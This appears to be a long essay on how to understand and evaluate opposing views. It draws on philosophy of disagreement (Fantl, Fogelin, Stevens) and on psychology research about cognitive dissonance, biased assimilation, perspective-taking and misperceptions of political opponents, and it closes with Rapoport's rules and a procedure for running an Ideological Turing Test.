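Therefore she should sometimes disregard an argument without having found out what is wrong with it.

Few people would object if the argument were one of Zeno's ancient proofs that nothing moves. But Fantl also means his conclusion to cover disputed matters, including vaccination, global warming and who shot President Kennedy.

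The argument depends mainly on its first premise, which Fantl supports with the principle that unsurprising evidence is weak evidence. Gregory Stoutenburg's review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* illustrates this with a coin. Two heads in a row would be unsurprising from a fair coin, so they are weak evidence that the coin is biased. Similarly, because clever people have worked on every side of a public controversy, someone untrained in statistics should expect to meet a statistical argument she cannot fault, whether or not its conclusion is true. A statistician would learn more from failing to find a flaw, because she is fooled less often by false arguments. Fantl accepts the odd consequence that a novice may sometimes keep her knowledge more easily than an expert.

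A person can disregard an argument in this sense and still study it. Fantl allows that someone may engage with a closed mind, for example to understand the other person or to persuade an audience, but he thinks this often goes badly. He imagines a friend who has come to believe in QAnon, a conspiracy theory about Satan-worshippers in government, and who wants a point-by-point reply to a list of websites. Pretending to be open to persuasion would deceive the friend, but admitting that nothing on the websites will change one's mind is likely to seem condescending. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more hopeful about such conversations. Fantl grants that they can be handled honestly and effectively, although he thinks this takes unusual charm. A person can at least ask what the friend finds convincing without implying that she might be convinced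 too.

### Whether this reasoning protects dogmatists

A man who is certain that vaccines cause autism can follow Fantl's four steps and dismiss every trial that contradicts him. Fantl replies that the principle applies only to people who really know. If a dish contains no peanuts, a cook can safely serve it to someone with a peanut allergy, even though a cook who is wrong about the ingredients may do terrible harm. The reply is correct, but the cook still needs a way to check the dish, and Fantl says his book offers little advice on how people can tell when they know something.

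A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises a further difficulty. Fantl agrees that a viewer would lose her knowledge that George Washington was the first American president if she heard many historians deny it on television. But she still knows it before the programme starts, so by Fantl's principle she should change the channel, a response the reviewer calls "ostrich epistemology".

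The reviewer also doubts that inexperience protects anyone's knowledge. A novice who cannot judge the arguments against her view is probably no better at judging the arguments for it. On the reviewer's account, her knowledge is protected by her reasonable belief that most specialists have not accepted the opposing argument. Fantl partly agrees, since he allows that a novice may lose her knowledge on learning that an expert could find no flaw in that argument. The reviewer seems right, and Alexander's trust in archaeologists fits the reviewer's account better than Fantl's.

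A reader can defend herself with base rates, the proportions of true claims in groups like the one in the example, without knowing that any particular claim is false. If 2 unorthodox claims in 100 are true, she can expect 84% of her conversions to be mistakes, which is reason enough to decline most of them. Stoutenburg concludes that readers of Fantl must choose between dogmatism and scepticism about ordinary controversial beliefs. A reader who relies on base rates can avoid that choice, because she doesn't claim to know that the views she declines are false. She can also check her estimate against earlier claims of the same kind, such as announced cures that researchers later tested.

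Dogmatists can manipulate this check too, because the base rate depends on how they group claims and which earlier claims they count as true. A surgeon's doubt about a common operation could be grouped with unorthodox medical claims, of which perhaps few succeed, or with specialists' doubts about their own fields, of which many more may turn out to be justified. An admirer of Velikovsky who judged past disputes by his own beliefs would find that the professors were usually wrong. Base rates are therefore useful against a dogmatist only where both sides would agree on which earlier claims were true, as they might about a drug that regulators later withdrew. If they dispute the record as well, each side will calculate a rate that favours itself.

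### Signs of bad faith

Even a plausible claim may not be worth discussing with someone who has no interest in reasons, but recognising such a person is harder than it sounds. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, the philosopher Robert Fogelin (2005) observes that calling someone pig-headed or biased is a specific charge, which we ought to be able to support. He explains that a pig-headed person resists reasons whose force he would recognise if he had less at stake. Warning signs therefore include relying on official statistics when they suit him but calling them worthless when they do not, and repeating a claim after conceding that it is false.

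A third is that he answers objections by complaining that his critic is uncharitable. Stevens draws here on the philosopher Claire Lockard, who shows that an arguer can reject an objection by demanding charity, without explaining what is wrong with the objection. The critic then has to repair the argument herself or look dim-witted or mean.

Sincere people sometimes show the same warning signs as people arguing in bad faith. A parent who switches from objecting to the speed of a vaccine trial to doubting the health ministry's honesty may be evading the question, or may have only just realized what worried them. Suppose 10 of 100 commenters are arguing in bad faith, and 8 of those 10 show a warning sign, as do 18 of the 90 sincere ones. A reader who dismisses everyone with a warning sign will dismiss 26 people, 18 of them sincere.

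Aikin and Talisse point out in *Deep Disagreements* that a person who wrongly gives up on reasoning with an opponent may miss something worth learning, and treats someone whom reasons could have moved as if only manipulation would work. Mistaking a troll for a sincere arguer often wastes no more than an hour, so brief engagement is the better choice when the reader is unsure. She can ask what the arguer would accept as evidence against his claim, and stop if he ignores the question. Declining to engage can also do harm. *Obligated to Respond*, a forum post, complains that a person who is challenged must either "burn an hour of my life" on a reply or take the damage that silence does.

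Stevens also thinks that readers do not always have to argue in good faith. A reader who has strong grounds for thinking that someone's beliefs are very harmful, and that he cannot be trusted, may try to change his mind without seriously considering changing her own. Fantl's worry about deception applies fully here, and Stevens's view is easiest to accept when a great deal of harm is at stake.

### Views that recruit and views that demean

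Trying to see the world through some views is dangerous, even for a reader who expects to reject them. Stevens gives the example of red-pilling, a recruitment practice on the American radical right. Recruiters immerse a newcomer in their outlook until it replaces her own, without relying on reasons to persuade her. Emic charity requires an interpreter to learn how the world looks to the arguer, which gives such recruiters the opportunity they want.

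Aikin and Talisse studied the writings of neo-reactionaries, who reject liberal democracy. Neo-reactionaries believe that universities, the press and the civil service form a "Cathedral" that has brainwashed almost everyone, so they can treat any objection as a symptom of the brainwashing. Aikin and Talisse answer that the same suspicion applies to the neo-reactionaries, since a well-designed illusion would include people who offer false ways out of it. Neither side can then claim to be the one that escaped the illusion, and both have to give reasons again.

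That is a good answer for a reader who still has some distance from the material. Someone who is lonely, or less skilled in argument than the recruiter, may not keep that distance for long. Stevens thinks such people may refuse to engage to protect themselves. A reader who has to study the material anyway, such as a journalist, could reduce the risk by reading its critics alongside it and discussing it with colleagues.

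Self-protection can also justify refusing to understand a view when there is no danger of being converted to it. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus Jr., in *Wrongful Requests and Strategic Refusals to Understand*, argues that it is sometimes wrong even to ask a person to understand a line of thought. In an example she takes from the legal scholar Patricia Williams, white people ask people of colour to understand racial profiling by imagining themselves in white people's place, which means asking people of colour to see themselves as frightening and unwanted. *Resisting Wrongful Explanations* (2021) argues that an explanation succeeds only if the listener gives up or revises some of her background assumptions, so she can resist it by refusing to do so.

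Stevens agrees that people may refuse charity to a worldview that humiliates them, depending on how much harm they risk and what is at stake. She adds that it can be wrong for someone with considerable power over them to demand that charity. A manager who asks a disabled employee to see the merits of the view that disabled people are a burden may harm her as well as take up her time.

Such a refusal is not evidence that the view is false, and other people can still study it. Readers whom the view does not demean can often do so more easily, although they may also overlook the harm it does. Flowerree argues that under oppression, shared concepts and standards of evidence are biased against marginalised people, so charitable interpreters tend to miss harm done to those people. Those who study the view therefore need to hear from the people it concerns.

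Fantl goes further, arguing that even people whom a view does not target may owe it to others to refuse to consider it. According to the magazine *Rationale*, he thinks that treating Holocaust denial as a live possibility fails to show proper solidarity with its victims. He also argues that universities should not invite speakers whose words they know to be false and demeaning. Stoutenburg objects that an invitation need not honour the speaker. When Columbia University received the Iranian president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the university's president, Lee Bollinger, introduced him by condemning his Holocaust denial and support for terrorism. A host can therefore avoid endorsing a guest, but the event may still have harmed the people Ahmadinejad had demeaned.

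### When common ground may be missing

Two sincere and capable people may still fail to resolve a disagreement because they have too little common ground. Fogelin began with ordinary arguments in an essay first published in 1985. Two people planning a shopping trip might disagree because one wants to buy the fish last so it stays fresh, while the other replies that the ice cream would melt. They can settle this because both prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream and both know the local roads. Baseball fans who disagree about a player's record can look it up. Fogelin calls such exchanges normal because the parties share many beliefs and preferences and agree on how to resolve a dispute.

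In a deep disagreement they lack this background, because their dispute comes from a clash between basic commitments that Fogelin calls framework propositions. His example is racial quotas in affirmative action. Opponents say that quotas burden individuals who did nothing wrong and help some who suffered no disadvantage. Supporters reply that a group suffered the injustice and has a claim to redress. Both sides may accept the same history and statistics, but one assumes that only individuals have moral claims and the other that groups have them too. Fogelin saw no rational way to decide between these assumptions and concluded that arguments cannot resolve deep disagreements.

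Other philosophers have disputed nearly every part of this. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, reports Richard Feldman's reply that framework propositions pose no special difficulty for rational argument. Aikin and Talisse argue, much as Davidson would, that two people who shared no beliefs could not disagree, because they would not be talking about the same things. Actual disagreements are therefore only more or less deep. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, adds that convincing examples are hard to establish. Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine seem to have had different standards of evidence about the heavens, since Galileo used observation and Bellarmine used the Bible. But the philosopher Paul Boghossian replies that Bellarmine used ordinary standards to reach the surprising conclusion that the Bible was a reliable authority on astronomy.

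Even if Fogelin is right, his conclusion is about resolving a dispute, not understanding it. He explains the case for quotas clearly enough for an opponent to follow, although he thinks no argument could settle the matter. Caravello (2018), in *Empathy, Open-Mindedness and Virtue in Argumentation*, holds that responsible arguers should try to simulate the outlook even of people who reject their most basic assumptions. Stevens is more cautious, because emic charity requires some common ground. But she thinks people seldom lack it entirely, and can rarely tell that they do without first trying to understand each other.

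A reader who suspects a deep disagreement can look for a source of evidence that both sides already use. The parent distrusts the vaccine mainly because regulators withdrew a drug. So although the parent may seem to reject everything officials say, the parent believes regulators at least when they admit a mistake. A doctor could begin with the regulators' record of withdrawing vaccines and how long each withdrawal took.

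## Dealing with the discomfort an opposing view causes

A doctor who has told many families that approved vaccines are safe may feel uncomfortable reading about vaccines that regulators approved and later withdrew. He may start to skim, hunt for faults in the source, or stop reading. To consider these cases fairly, he needs to know what is bothering him and how it affects his judgement.

### Conflict, threat and disgust

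Psychologists often explain the discomfort an opposing view causes with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict with one another. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues define two beliefs as inconsistent if they bear on each other and one implies the opposite of the other. Their example is Paul, who condemns cruelty to animals while eating a steak. Paul can relieve his discomfort by giving up meat or by persuading himself that "ethical" meat harms no animals.

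In everyday use, people call almost any bad reaction to an opposing view "cognitive dissonance". The doctor has it in Festinger's sense if he believed that regulators never approve an unsafe vaccine, because the record contradicts that belief. But he might accept the whole record and still dread mentioning it at the hospital, where colleagues regard people who doubt vaccines as cranks. His beliefs are then consistent, and he is worried about his standing and how he sees himself. If he comes across a website that calls vaccinated children "damaged", he may feel moral disgust, although he already knew that some people say cruel things.

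The doctor can resolve the conflict between his beliefs by correcting one of them. He might conclude, for example, that approved vaccines are nearly always safe and that regulators withdraw the exceptions. More facts may not help if he fears for his identity. In the experiments for *When Beliefs Yield*, people who had first written about a personal value unrelated to the dispute judged opposing evidence more fairly, which suggests that they had been protecting their identity as well as their opinion. Disgust is a reasonable response to the cruelty on the website, but the doctor still has to check any factual claim that appears beside it.

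### Writing against one's own opinion

Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith ran the best-known early test of cognitive dissonance theory in 1959. They gave people a boring task and paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who received $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, while people who had lied for $1 eased the conflict between what they had said and what they believed by deciding that the task had not been so dull.

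Later researchers varied how free people were to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. In the induced-compliance experiment, students write an essay against their own opinion. The experimenter reminds some of them that they may decline and tells the others to write. According to the theory, students who feel free cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so their opinions should shift further towards the essay. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of this kind, 2.4 standard deviations, but they had only ten students in each group.

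Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most laboratories asked for arguments in favour of higher tuition fees. A comparison group wrote about other policies the university might examine. Students who were reminded that they could decline felt much freer to do so than those who were simply told to write, with average ratings of 6.5 and 4.4 on a nine-point scale. However, the reminder made no difference to their opinions. Support for higher fees averaged 2.60 out of 9 among students who received the reminder, 2.66 among those who did not, and 2.14 in the comparison group.

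Choice therefore did not have the predicted effect, but writing the opposing case did shift opinions by about half a point. Both groups that wrote it also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the comparison group. But among the students who were free to refuse, those who felt worst ended up less favourable to the fee increase, which is hard to explain if students changed their minds to relieve the discomfort. They may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons for the increase.

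Critics replied that the students without a reminder had rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. A reanalysis of the data, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, found that students who wrote the opposing essay shifted their opinions only if they reported feeling free. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a *Psychology Today* column that the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones co-wrote, adds that only one of the two experiments in the 1983 article had produced the effect.

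The replication team answered most of this in Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier studies in which the "low choice" groups had felt even freer, yet the researchers had still counted the results as support for the theory. They also offered another explanation of the reanalysis. Students with strong opinions may both feel less free to write against them and be less likely to change them, so feeling freer would be correlated with changing opinions even if dissonance played no part. They agreed that the failure of one method does not refute the theory.

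Many of the older studies had only 10 to 25 people in each group, so the replication is much better evidence about the effect of choice. It does not undermine the more modest claim that arguing against one's own opinion is uncomfortable. A reader who drafts an opponent's case will probably like it slightly more afterwards, whether or not it is a good one.

### How people rate unwelcome evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. For each study, the student first read a card stating only the result, then a description of the method with critics' objections.

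Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters gave the deterrence study an average of 1.5 for how well the researchers had conducted it, and gave the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3. Psychologists call this pattern biased assimilation. The students also reported how each study had changed their support for capital punishment:

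| Study | Students | After the result alone | After the method and objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty deters | Supporters | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Death penalty deters | Opponents | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Death penalty does not deter | Supporters | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Death penalty does not deter | Opponents | −0.9 | −0.8 |

When participants knew only a study's result, both groups shifted their views toward the evidence. Once they read about the method, they had something to object to, and they dismissed the study they disliked. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer examining arguments against their beliefs and judge them to be weaker. A reader who does this can feel thorough because she is finding faults, and not notice how little she looked for them in the study she liked.

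Doubting a study because of its result can be rational. If a thermometer in a snowy garden reads 30°C, it is sensible to conclude that the thermometer is broken. Lord and colleagues accepted this, but they thought the students were wrong to use their belief to discount one study and then count the remaining study as new support for that belief.

The students also reported that the mixed evidence as a whole had strengthened their original opinions. Many writers concluded that evidence drives opponents further apart, but later research has mostly contradicted them. Researchers did not find this effect when they measured opinions before and after, instead of asking people how far their opinions had moved. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 study by Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, describes genuine polarization as "a real but infrequent outcome".

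Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, also pointed out that all the students in 1979 had read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock gave 118 people that mixture, they found the same lopsided ratings and the same reports of growing conviction. They had also randomly assigned other people to read only favourable studies, only unfavourable ones, or none about capital punishment. But across these groups, opinions moved, if at all, towards the evidence. According to *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, replacing two unfavourable studies with two favourable ones would raise support for capital punishment by an estimated 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, although the estimates for opponents were too uncertain to rule out no change. Guess and Coppock found no backlash on gun control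 either, in a national sample of 2,122 people soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando.

Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people can polarize even when they evaluate evidence without bias. Suppose a regulator halts vaccinations for a week to investigate one illness. The doctor, who trusts the regulator, is reassured that the system is careful. The parent, who remembers the withdrawn drug, suspects that officials know more than they admit. Both responses make sense given what each person already believes.

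People may care too little about the death penalty or the minimum wage to defend their opinions hard, so Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked participants which issues mattered most to them and used a language model to write arguments against their positions on those issues. Calm arguments did not make people more extreme and sometimes made them more moderate. People hardened their positions only when the arguments attacked them harshly. Someone who wants to understand an opposing view should therefore start with a calm advocate and avoid judging the view by an insulting version she heard first.

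### Expecting it to feel worse than it does

People can also avoid the discomfort by not reading the other side, which psychologists call selective exposure. Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, offered people on both sides of the same-sex marriage debate a chance to win extra money if they read statements they disagreed with. About two-thirds turned it down. In further studies of elections, guns, abortion and other issues, liberals and conservatives were about equally reluctant to hear from each other.

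Many people who avoid opposing views may overestimate how bad hearing them will feel. Charles Dorison, Julia Minson and Todd Rogers (2019) asked Hillary Clinton's voters to predict how they would feel while watching Donald Trump's inaugural address, and found that they expected to feel worse than viewers actually did. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by the other party's senators. They underestimated how much of the speeches they would agree with, and correcting their forecasts made them more willing to listen.

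A reader can check this by rating how unpleasant she expects an article to be, from one to ten, and rating it again after she reads it. After five or six articles, she will know whether she tends to exaggerate. But senators and presidents usually write their speeches for a broad public, so these findings are no reason to expect material that demeans the reader to be mild.

### Reversing the result

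Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested two instructions for reducing biased reading, again using evidence about capital punishment. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the study had produced the opposite result. The first instruction did little, but students given the second showed much less bias. Considering the opposite also helped in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

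These results make sense if biased readers already believe they are being fair. The doctor may dismiss a report of side effects because it covers only 40 patients. If he asks whether he would have accepted a study of 40 patients that found no side effects, he may realise that the study's size was not what bothered him. The exercise differs from imagining oneself in the opponent's place, because the doctor keeps his own standards and changes only the result.

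The strategy has better support as a way to rate evidence evenly than as a way to bring opponents' conclusions closer together. Such remedies need repeated testing. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported on another plausible one, finding that people became more moderate when asked to explain step by step how a policy works. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three later studies, with 306 to 405 participants each, that all failed to reproduce the key findings.

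Delaying the verdict can help, but only if the reader has not already started to lean one way. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) found that people who had not yet committed to a decision interpreted new information in favour of their first inclination. Someone who dislikes an article's headline and promises to decide tomorrow may therefore spend the day collecting objections. She would do better to delay learning the conclusion, for example by asking a friend to cover a study's result while she judges its method.

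A reader can also write down beforehand what would change her mind. Vaidis and colleagues did something similar when they submitted their design and planned analyses for approval before collecting any data. Their critics had made no such commitment, and the two sides disagreed about how free a "low choice" group may feel. If they had agreed on a number in advance, neither side could have chosen one to suit the result. Sleegers and colleagues asked whether anyone would have complained about the length of the essays or the effects of the pandemic if the experiment had succeeded.

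The reason for writing down such a standard comes from scientific practice, but a private reader has no editor to hold her to it. She can also set the standard so high that nothing could meet it. The doctor might write that he would reconsider a vaccine if a trial of a million children showed harm, knowing that nobody will run such a trial. He could guard against this by asking someone who disagrees with him whether the standard is reasonable.

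### What the discomfort shows about the view

Being upset by an idea is probably weak evidence about whether it is true. Like being persuaded by an argument, it is evidence only if true and false ideas affect the reader at different rates. There is little reason to expect a large difference, since a false accusation can hurt as much as a deserved one. What upsets a reader depends mainly on what she already believes and whom she wants to please. Even so, some people treat their revulsion at an idea as a sign that it is false, while others assume that an idea must be true because it hurts.

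In a 1997 essay against human cloning, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that, on moral questions, repugnance can express a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. Sometimes it does, but people have also felt repugnance at interracial marriages. Someone who trusts the feeling must therefore explain why it is reliable in this case, and that explanation then serves as the argument.

An expert's unease about a particular step in an argument is more informative than unease about its conclusion. A statistician who feels that something is wrong with a table has often seen similar tables with errors in them. Her feeling is a reason to check the figures, because it comes from that experience and would arise whichever side the figures favoured. Unease that she feels only when she reads the conclusion doesn't have this basis.

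### Diagnosing dissonance in other people

Anyone who learns about dissonance can use it to explain away opponents. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* answers an article in *The New Yorker* that questioned whether cognitive dissonance exists. Most of the column discusses evidence, including the dispute about choice in the replication, but it also reports that two experts gave the journalist their criticisms and that she left them out. It concludes that she "selectively avoided information", as dissonance theory would predict.

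She may have done so, or she may have run out of space, or considered the criticisms and found them weak. She could just as easily reply that researchers who have built careers on the theory are avoiding the discomfort of doubting it. Neither claim about motives helps a reader decide whether the replication was sound.

Such a diagnosis is also very hard to refute. Sleegers and colleagues point out that, according to the theory, people can relieve dissonance in many ways, such as changing their minds, treating the matter as trivial or blaming their discomfort on something else. Any of these responses from an opponent therefore seems to confirm the diagnosis. The diagnosis resembles the neo-reactionaries' claim that anyone who objects to them has been brainwashed.

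Each side in a debate can accuse the other of bias, and each will be partly right. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and Clark (2018) examined the charges of bias that American liberals and conservatives make against each other. They combined the results of many experiments and found that both groups were biased in favour of their own side, to a similar degree. Bias alone is therefore not enough reason to dismiss an opponent's argument, since the same reason would apply to one's own.

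People sometimes believe things because the alternative is painful, and it can be useful to say so after answering their reasons. But a doctor who says it first may never hear those reasons. If he decides that the parent distrusts the vaccine to avoid feeling guilty about missed appointments, he will hear anything the parent says about officials as an excuse, including the story of the withdrawn drug.

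## Finding out what opponents believe and testing your account of it

Imagining yourself in someone else's position is a poor way to find out what they think, although common sense recommends it. A doctor who wants to hear a parent's reasons may try to save time by imagining being a worried parent, noticing what would worry him, and preparing an answer.

### Asking works better than imagining

Psychologists distinguish perspective-taking, which is imagining yourself in someone else's position, from perspective-getting, which is asking them. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described tests of insight into other people to 336 respondents. About two-thirds predicted that perspective-taking would make participants more accurate.

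In 25 experiments, telling people to adopt another person's perspective did not reliably improve their judgments of that person. Participants judged emotions from photographs of faces, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones, and predicted which jokes or activities a stranger or a spouse would like. Those given the instruction tried harder to adopt the other person's perspective and became somewhat less likely to assume that the other person saw things as they did, but their new assumptions were no more accurate. Across all the experiments, they did slightly worse than people who weren't given the instruction, by 0.23 standard deviations.

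The last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The rest used whatever strategy they liked.

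| Preparation | Answers predicted exactly, out of 20 | Answers predictors thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements | 6.4 or 7.4, depending on the half | 13.5 or 14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Predictors who had asked still got more than half of their predictions wrong, perhaps because they had to turn spoken answers into numbers. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. All the groups greatly overestimated their accuracy, and those who had asked rated their confidence no higher than the others did on a scale from 0 to 10. A doctor who has guessed the parent's reasons may therefore feel as certain as one who has heard them.

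Couples often agree, so someone who assumes that her partner shares her opinions will often be right, but opponents disagree about at least one thing. Eyal and colleagues point out that if researchers ask only about issues that divide two parties, any instruction that discourages people from assuming agreement will raise their scores, even if they learn nothing about the other party. A doctor who takes the parent's perspective may therefore remember that the parent sees the vaccine differently, but he won't learn about a withdrawn drug he has never heard of. He may also misjudge the parent's motives. In earlier experiments on competitive negotiation, people who took their opponents' perspective overestimated how selfish those opponents would be.

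Asking has limits too. People can usually report what they believe, but they are less reliable about how they came to believe it. The parent can say that officials admit harms too late, yet may be wrong about how much the withdrawn drug contributed to that opinion. Someone who expects a lecture from a doctor may also give a more acceptable answer than the true one.

Imagining an opponent can make a person less receptive as well as less accurate. *Why Putting Yourself in Their Shoes Might Backfire* (Waikar, 2019) describes experiments by Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker, who asked nearly 500 Reddit users to write arguments against their own opinion of universal health care. Writing the arguments softened participants' opinions somewhat, as it did in the replication by Vaidis and colleagues. But the benefit disappeared if participants first took an opponent's perspective.

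Tormala attributes this to the values behind the arguments. A liberal who simply looks for reasons against universal health care finds ones that a liberal can respect. But if she first imagines being a conservative, she writes stereotypically conservative arguments, which do not appeal to her. In a later experiment on universal basic income, people took the perspective of someone who shared their general politics but disagreed about that policy. They became more receptive than people who had only written opposing arguments.

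These experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether conservatives would have recognised the arguments. The imagined conservative may have been a caricature, or may have had real reasons that a liberal finds weak. A reader who wants to feel the force of an opposing view should start with someone who shares most of her values. The doctor might read a colleague who recommends every other vaccine but has doubts about this one, though he should not assume the parent has the same doubts.

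In *Be Mindwise*, Epley extends the warning to groups and countries in conflict. He argues that imagining the other side's point of view can drive them further apart, and that understanding comes from asking and listening.

### Mistaken pictures of the other side

People who do not ask their opponents what they believe rely on the picture they already have, which may be badly wrong. In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) surveyed 1,000 Americans about who supports the two main parties. On average, respondents thought that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6% were, and that 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. They also thought that 39% of Democrats belonged to a labour union, almost four times the true figure.

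Ahler and Sood suggest that people picture a group by the traits that distinguish it from others, even when few of its members have those traits. For example, if 10% of a party's supporters cycle to work, compared with 2% of everyone else, people may come to think of the party's supporters as cyclists, even though 90% of them do not cycle to work.

Respondents overestimated the size of such groups even in their own party, but they made larger errors about the other one. For seven of the eight groups in the survey, the people who followed politics most closely made the largest errors. Ahler and Sood suspect that media coverage teaches people these stereotypes, although a correlation cannot establish this.

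The survey's average overestimate of 342% depends heavily on the question about rich Republicans. A guess of 38.2% when the truth is 2.2% is an error of more than 1,600%. Without that question, the average falls to about 157%. Respondents overestimated the share of Republicans who are southerners by only 13%.

Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found that people who are unsure of a proportion shift their answers towards the middle, and so overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. People make the same errors about groups that have nothing to do with politics, such as Americans who have a passport or own a washing machine. Many of the wild guesses about how many Republicans are rich may therefore come from uncertainty about numbers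 rather than beliefs about Republicans.

In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) reply that this cannot be the whole explanation. Participants in their experiments saw sets of faces of which 45% were Black, and on average estimated that more than half were. People who only adjusted their answers towards a typical size for a minority would not go past 50%. Kardosh and Sklar think that minorities also attract attention and stay in memory, and that both processes probably contribute.

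Uncertainty might even explain why people make larger errors about the other party, since they tend to know fewer of its supporters. It is harder to see why uncertainty would affect people who follow politics closely more than others. Their errors fit Ahler and Sood's account better, and suggest that reading the news every day does not guarantee an understanding of one's opponents.

When interpreting opponents, mistakes about their values matter more than mistakes about their incomes. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* reports that Democrats and Republicans underestimate each other's support for democratic principles. One possible reason is that people judge a whole party's values by what some members do. Democrats who watched Republicans storm the Capitol after the 2020 election had some reason to suspect that other Republicans approved, but the rioters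 were not a representative sample of their party.

Correcting these mistakes may improve relations less than researchers hoped. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, found that the effects of such corrections were less robust and consistent than earlier work had suggested. An interpreter still needs accurate information about her opponents, even if it doesn't make her like them more.

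### Which version of a view to read

Most views exist in several versions, and a reader should choose among them according to what she wants to know.

The most common version of a view is the one that most of its holders would give if asked. It explains why people hold the view. The best sources for it are interviews, surveys with open questions and ordinary conversations. For the vaccine, the common version might be the parent's remark that the developers rushed it.

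The most influential version of a view is the one that legislators act on or that reaches the largest audience. Reading it in bills, manifestos and popular broadcasts helps a person predict what will happen if the view gains influence. A campaign group might use doubts about one vaccine to argue for abolishing every school vaccination requirement, a step that many hesitant parents have never considered and might oppose.

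The best-argued version of a view matters most to someone who wants to know whether the view is true. It may come from a specialist whom few people who hold the view have read, such as a statistician who argues that a trial was too small to detect rare harms.

Readers go wrong when they treat the common version of a view as the best case for it (a weak man) or attribute the best-argued version to most of its holders (an iron man). The version they need depends on the question, so an official writing a leaflet for parents needs the common version, while one deciding whether to license the vaccine needs the best-argued one.

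### Rapoport's rules

The simplest way to check an account of someone's view is to show it to that person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built this check into four rules for critics in his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. He credited them to Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist and social psychologist. In paraphrase, a critic should:

1. Restate the other person's position so well that the person is grateful and wishes to have put it that way.
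2. List the points on which they agree, especially any that most people would not accept.
3. Mention anything the critic has learned from the other person.
4. Only then begin to object.

The doctor might begin, "You think officials are slow to admit harm, so if a vaccine comes out quickly, children bear the risk until they do." The parent might answer, "I don't think they hide it, but I don't think they look for it either." After that correction, evidence that officials are honest would no longer help the doctor's case, but evidence that they actively search for side effects might. The doctor could add that he hadn't known about the earlier drug and agrees that regulators should have withdrawn it sooner.

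The first rule requires the critic's summary to be accurate and the other person to prefer its wording. A critic can earn thanks by quietly leaving out a weak step or adding a better reason. The other person may also reject an accurate summary because it makes an awkward consequence obvious. Asking the plainer question "Is that what you think, and what have I left out?" avoids some of these problems.

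The third rule can also encourage insincere compliments. If the doctor has learned nothing, he should skip it. The parent's approval is good evidence of the parent's own view but little evidence of what other hesitant parents think.

### How to run an Ideological Turing Test

The Ideological Turing Test checks an account against many holders of a view. A written version is easier to organise than Caplan's chat room.

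1. The reader writes a short statement of the opposing view in the first person.
2. She collects statements of similar length from people who really hold it.
3. She mixes them and gives them to other holders of the view, without the authors' names.
4. These judges either say how strongly they agree with each statement or try to pick out the impostor.
5. She compares the result for her statement with the results for the genuine ones.

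One judge is not enough, because someone guessing at random among five genuine statements and one imitation will miss the imitation five times out of six. With twelve judges, about two should choose it by luck. If six choose it, luck is an unlikely explanation, since six or more would choose it by chance less than once in a hundred tests.

The question judges are asked in the fourth step also matters. Judges who look for an impostor may catch her through a trivial slip, such as using a word the group avoids, even if she understands the group's reasons. Judges who only rate their agreement may accept a bland, uninformative statement. *Ideological Turing test*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a harder standard by requiring a person to state the view as clearly and persuasively as its proponents do.

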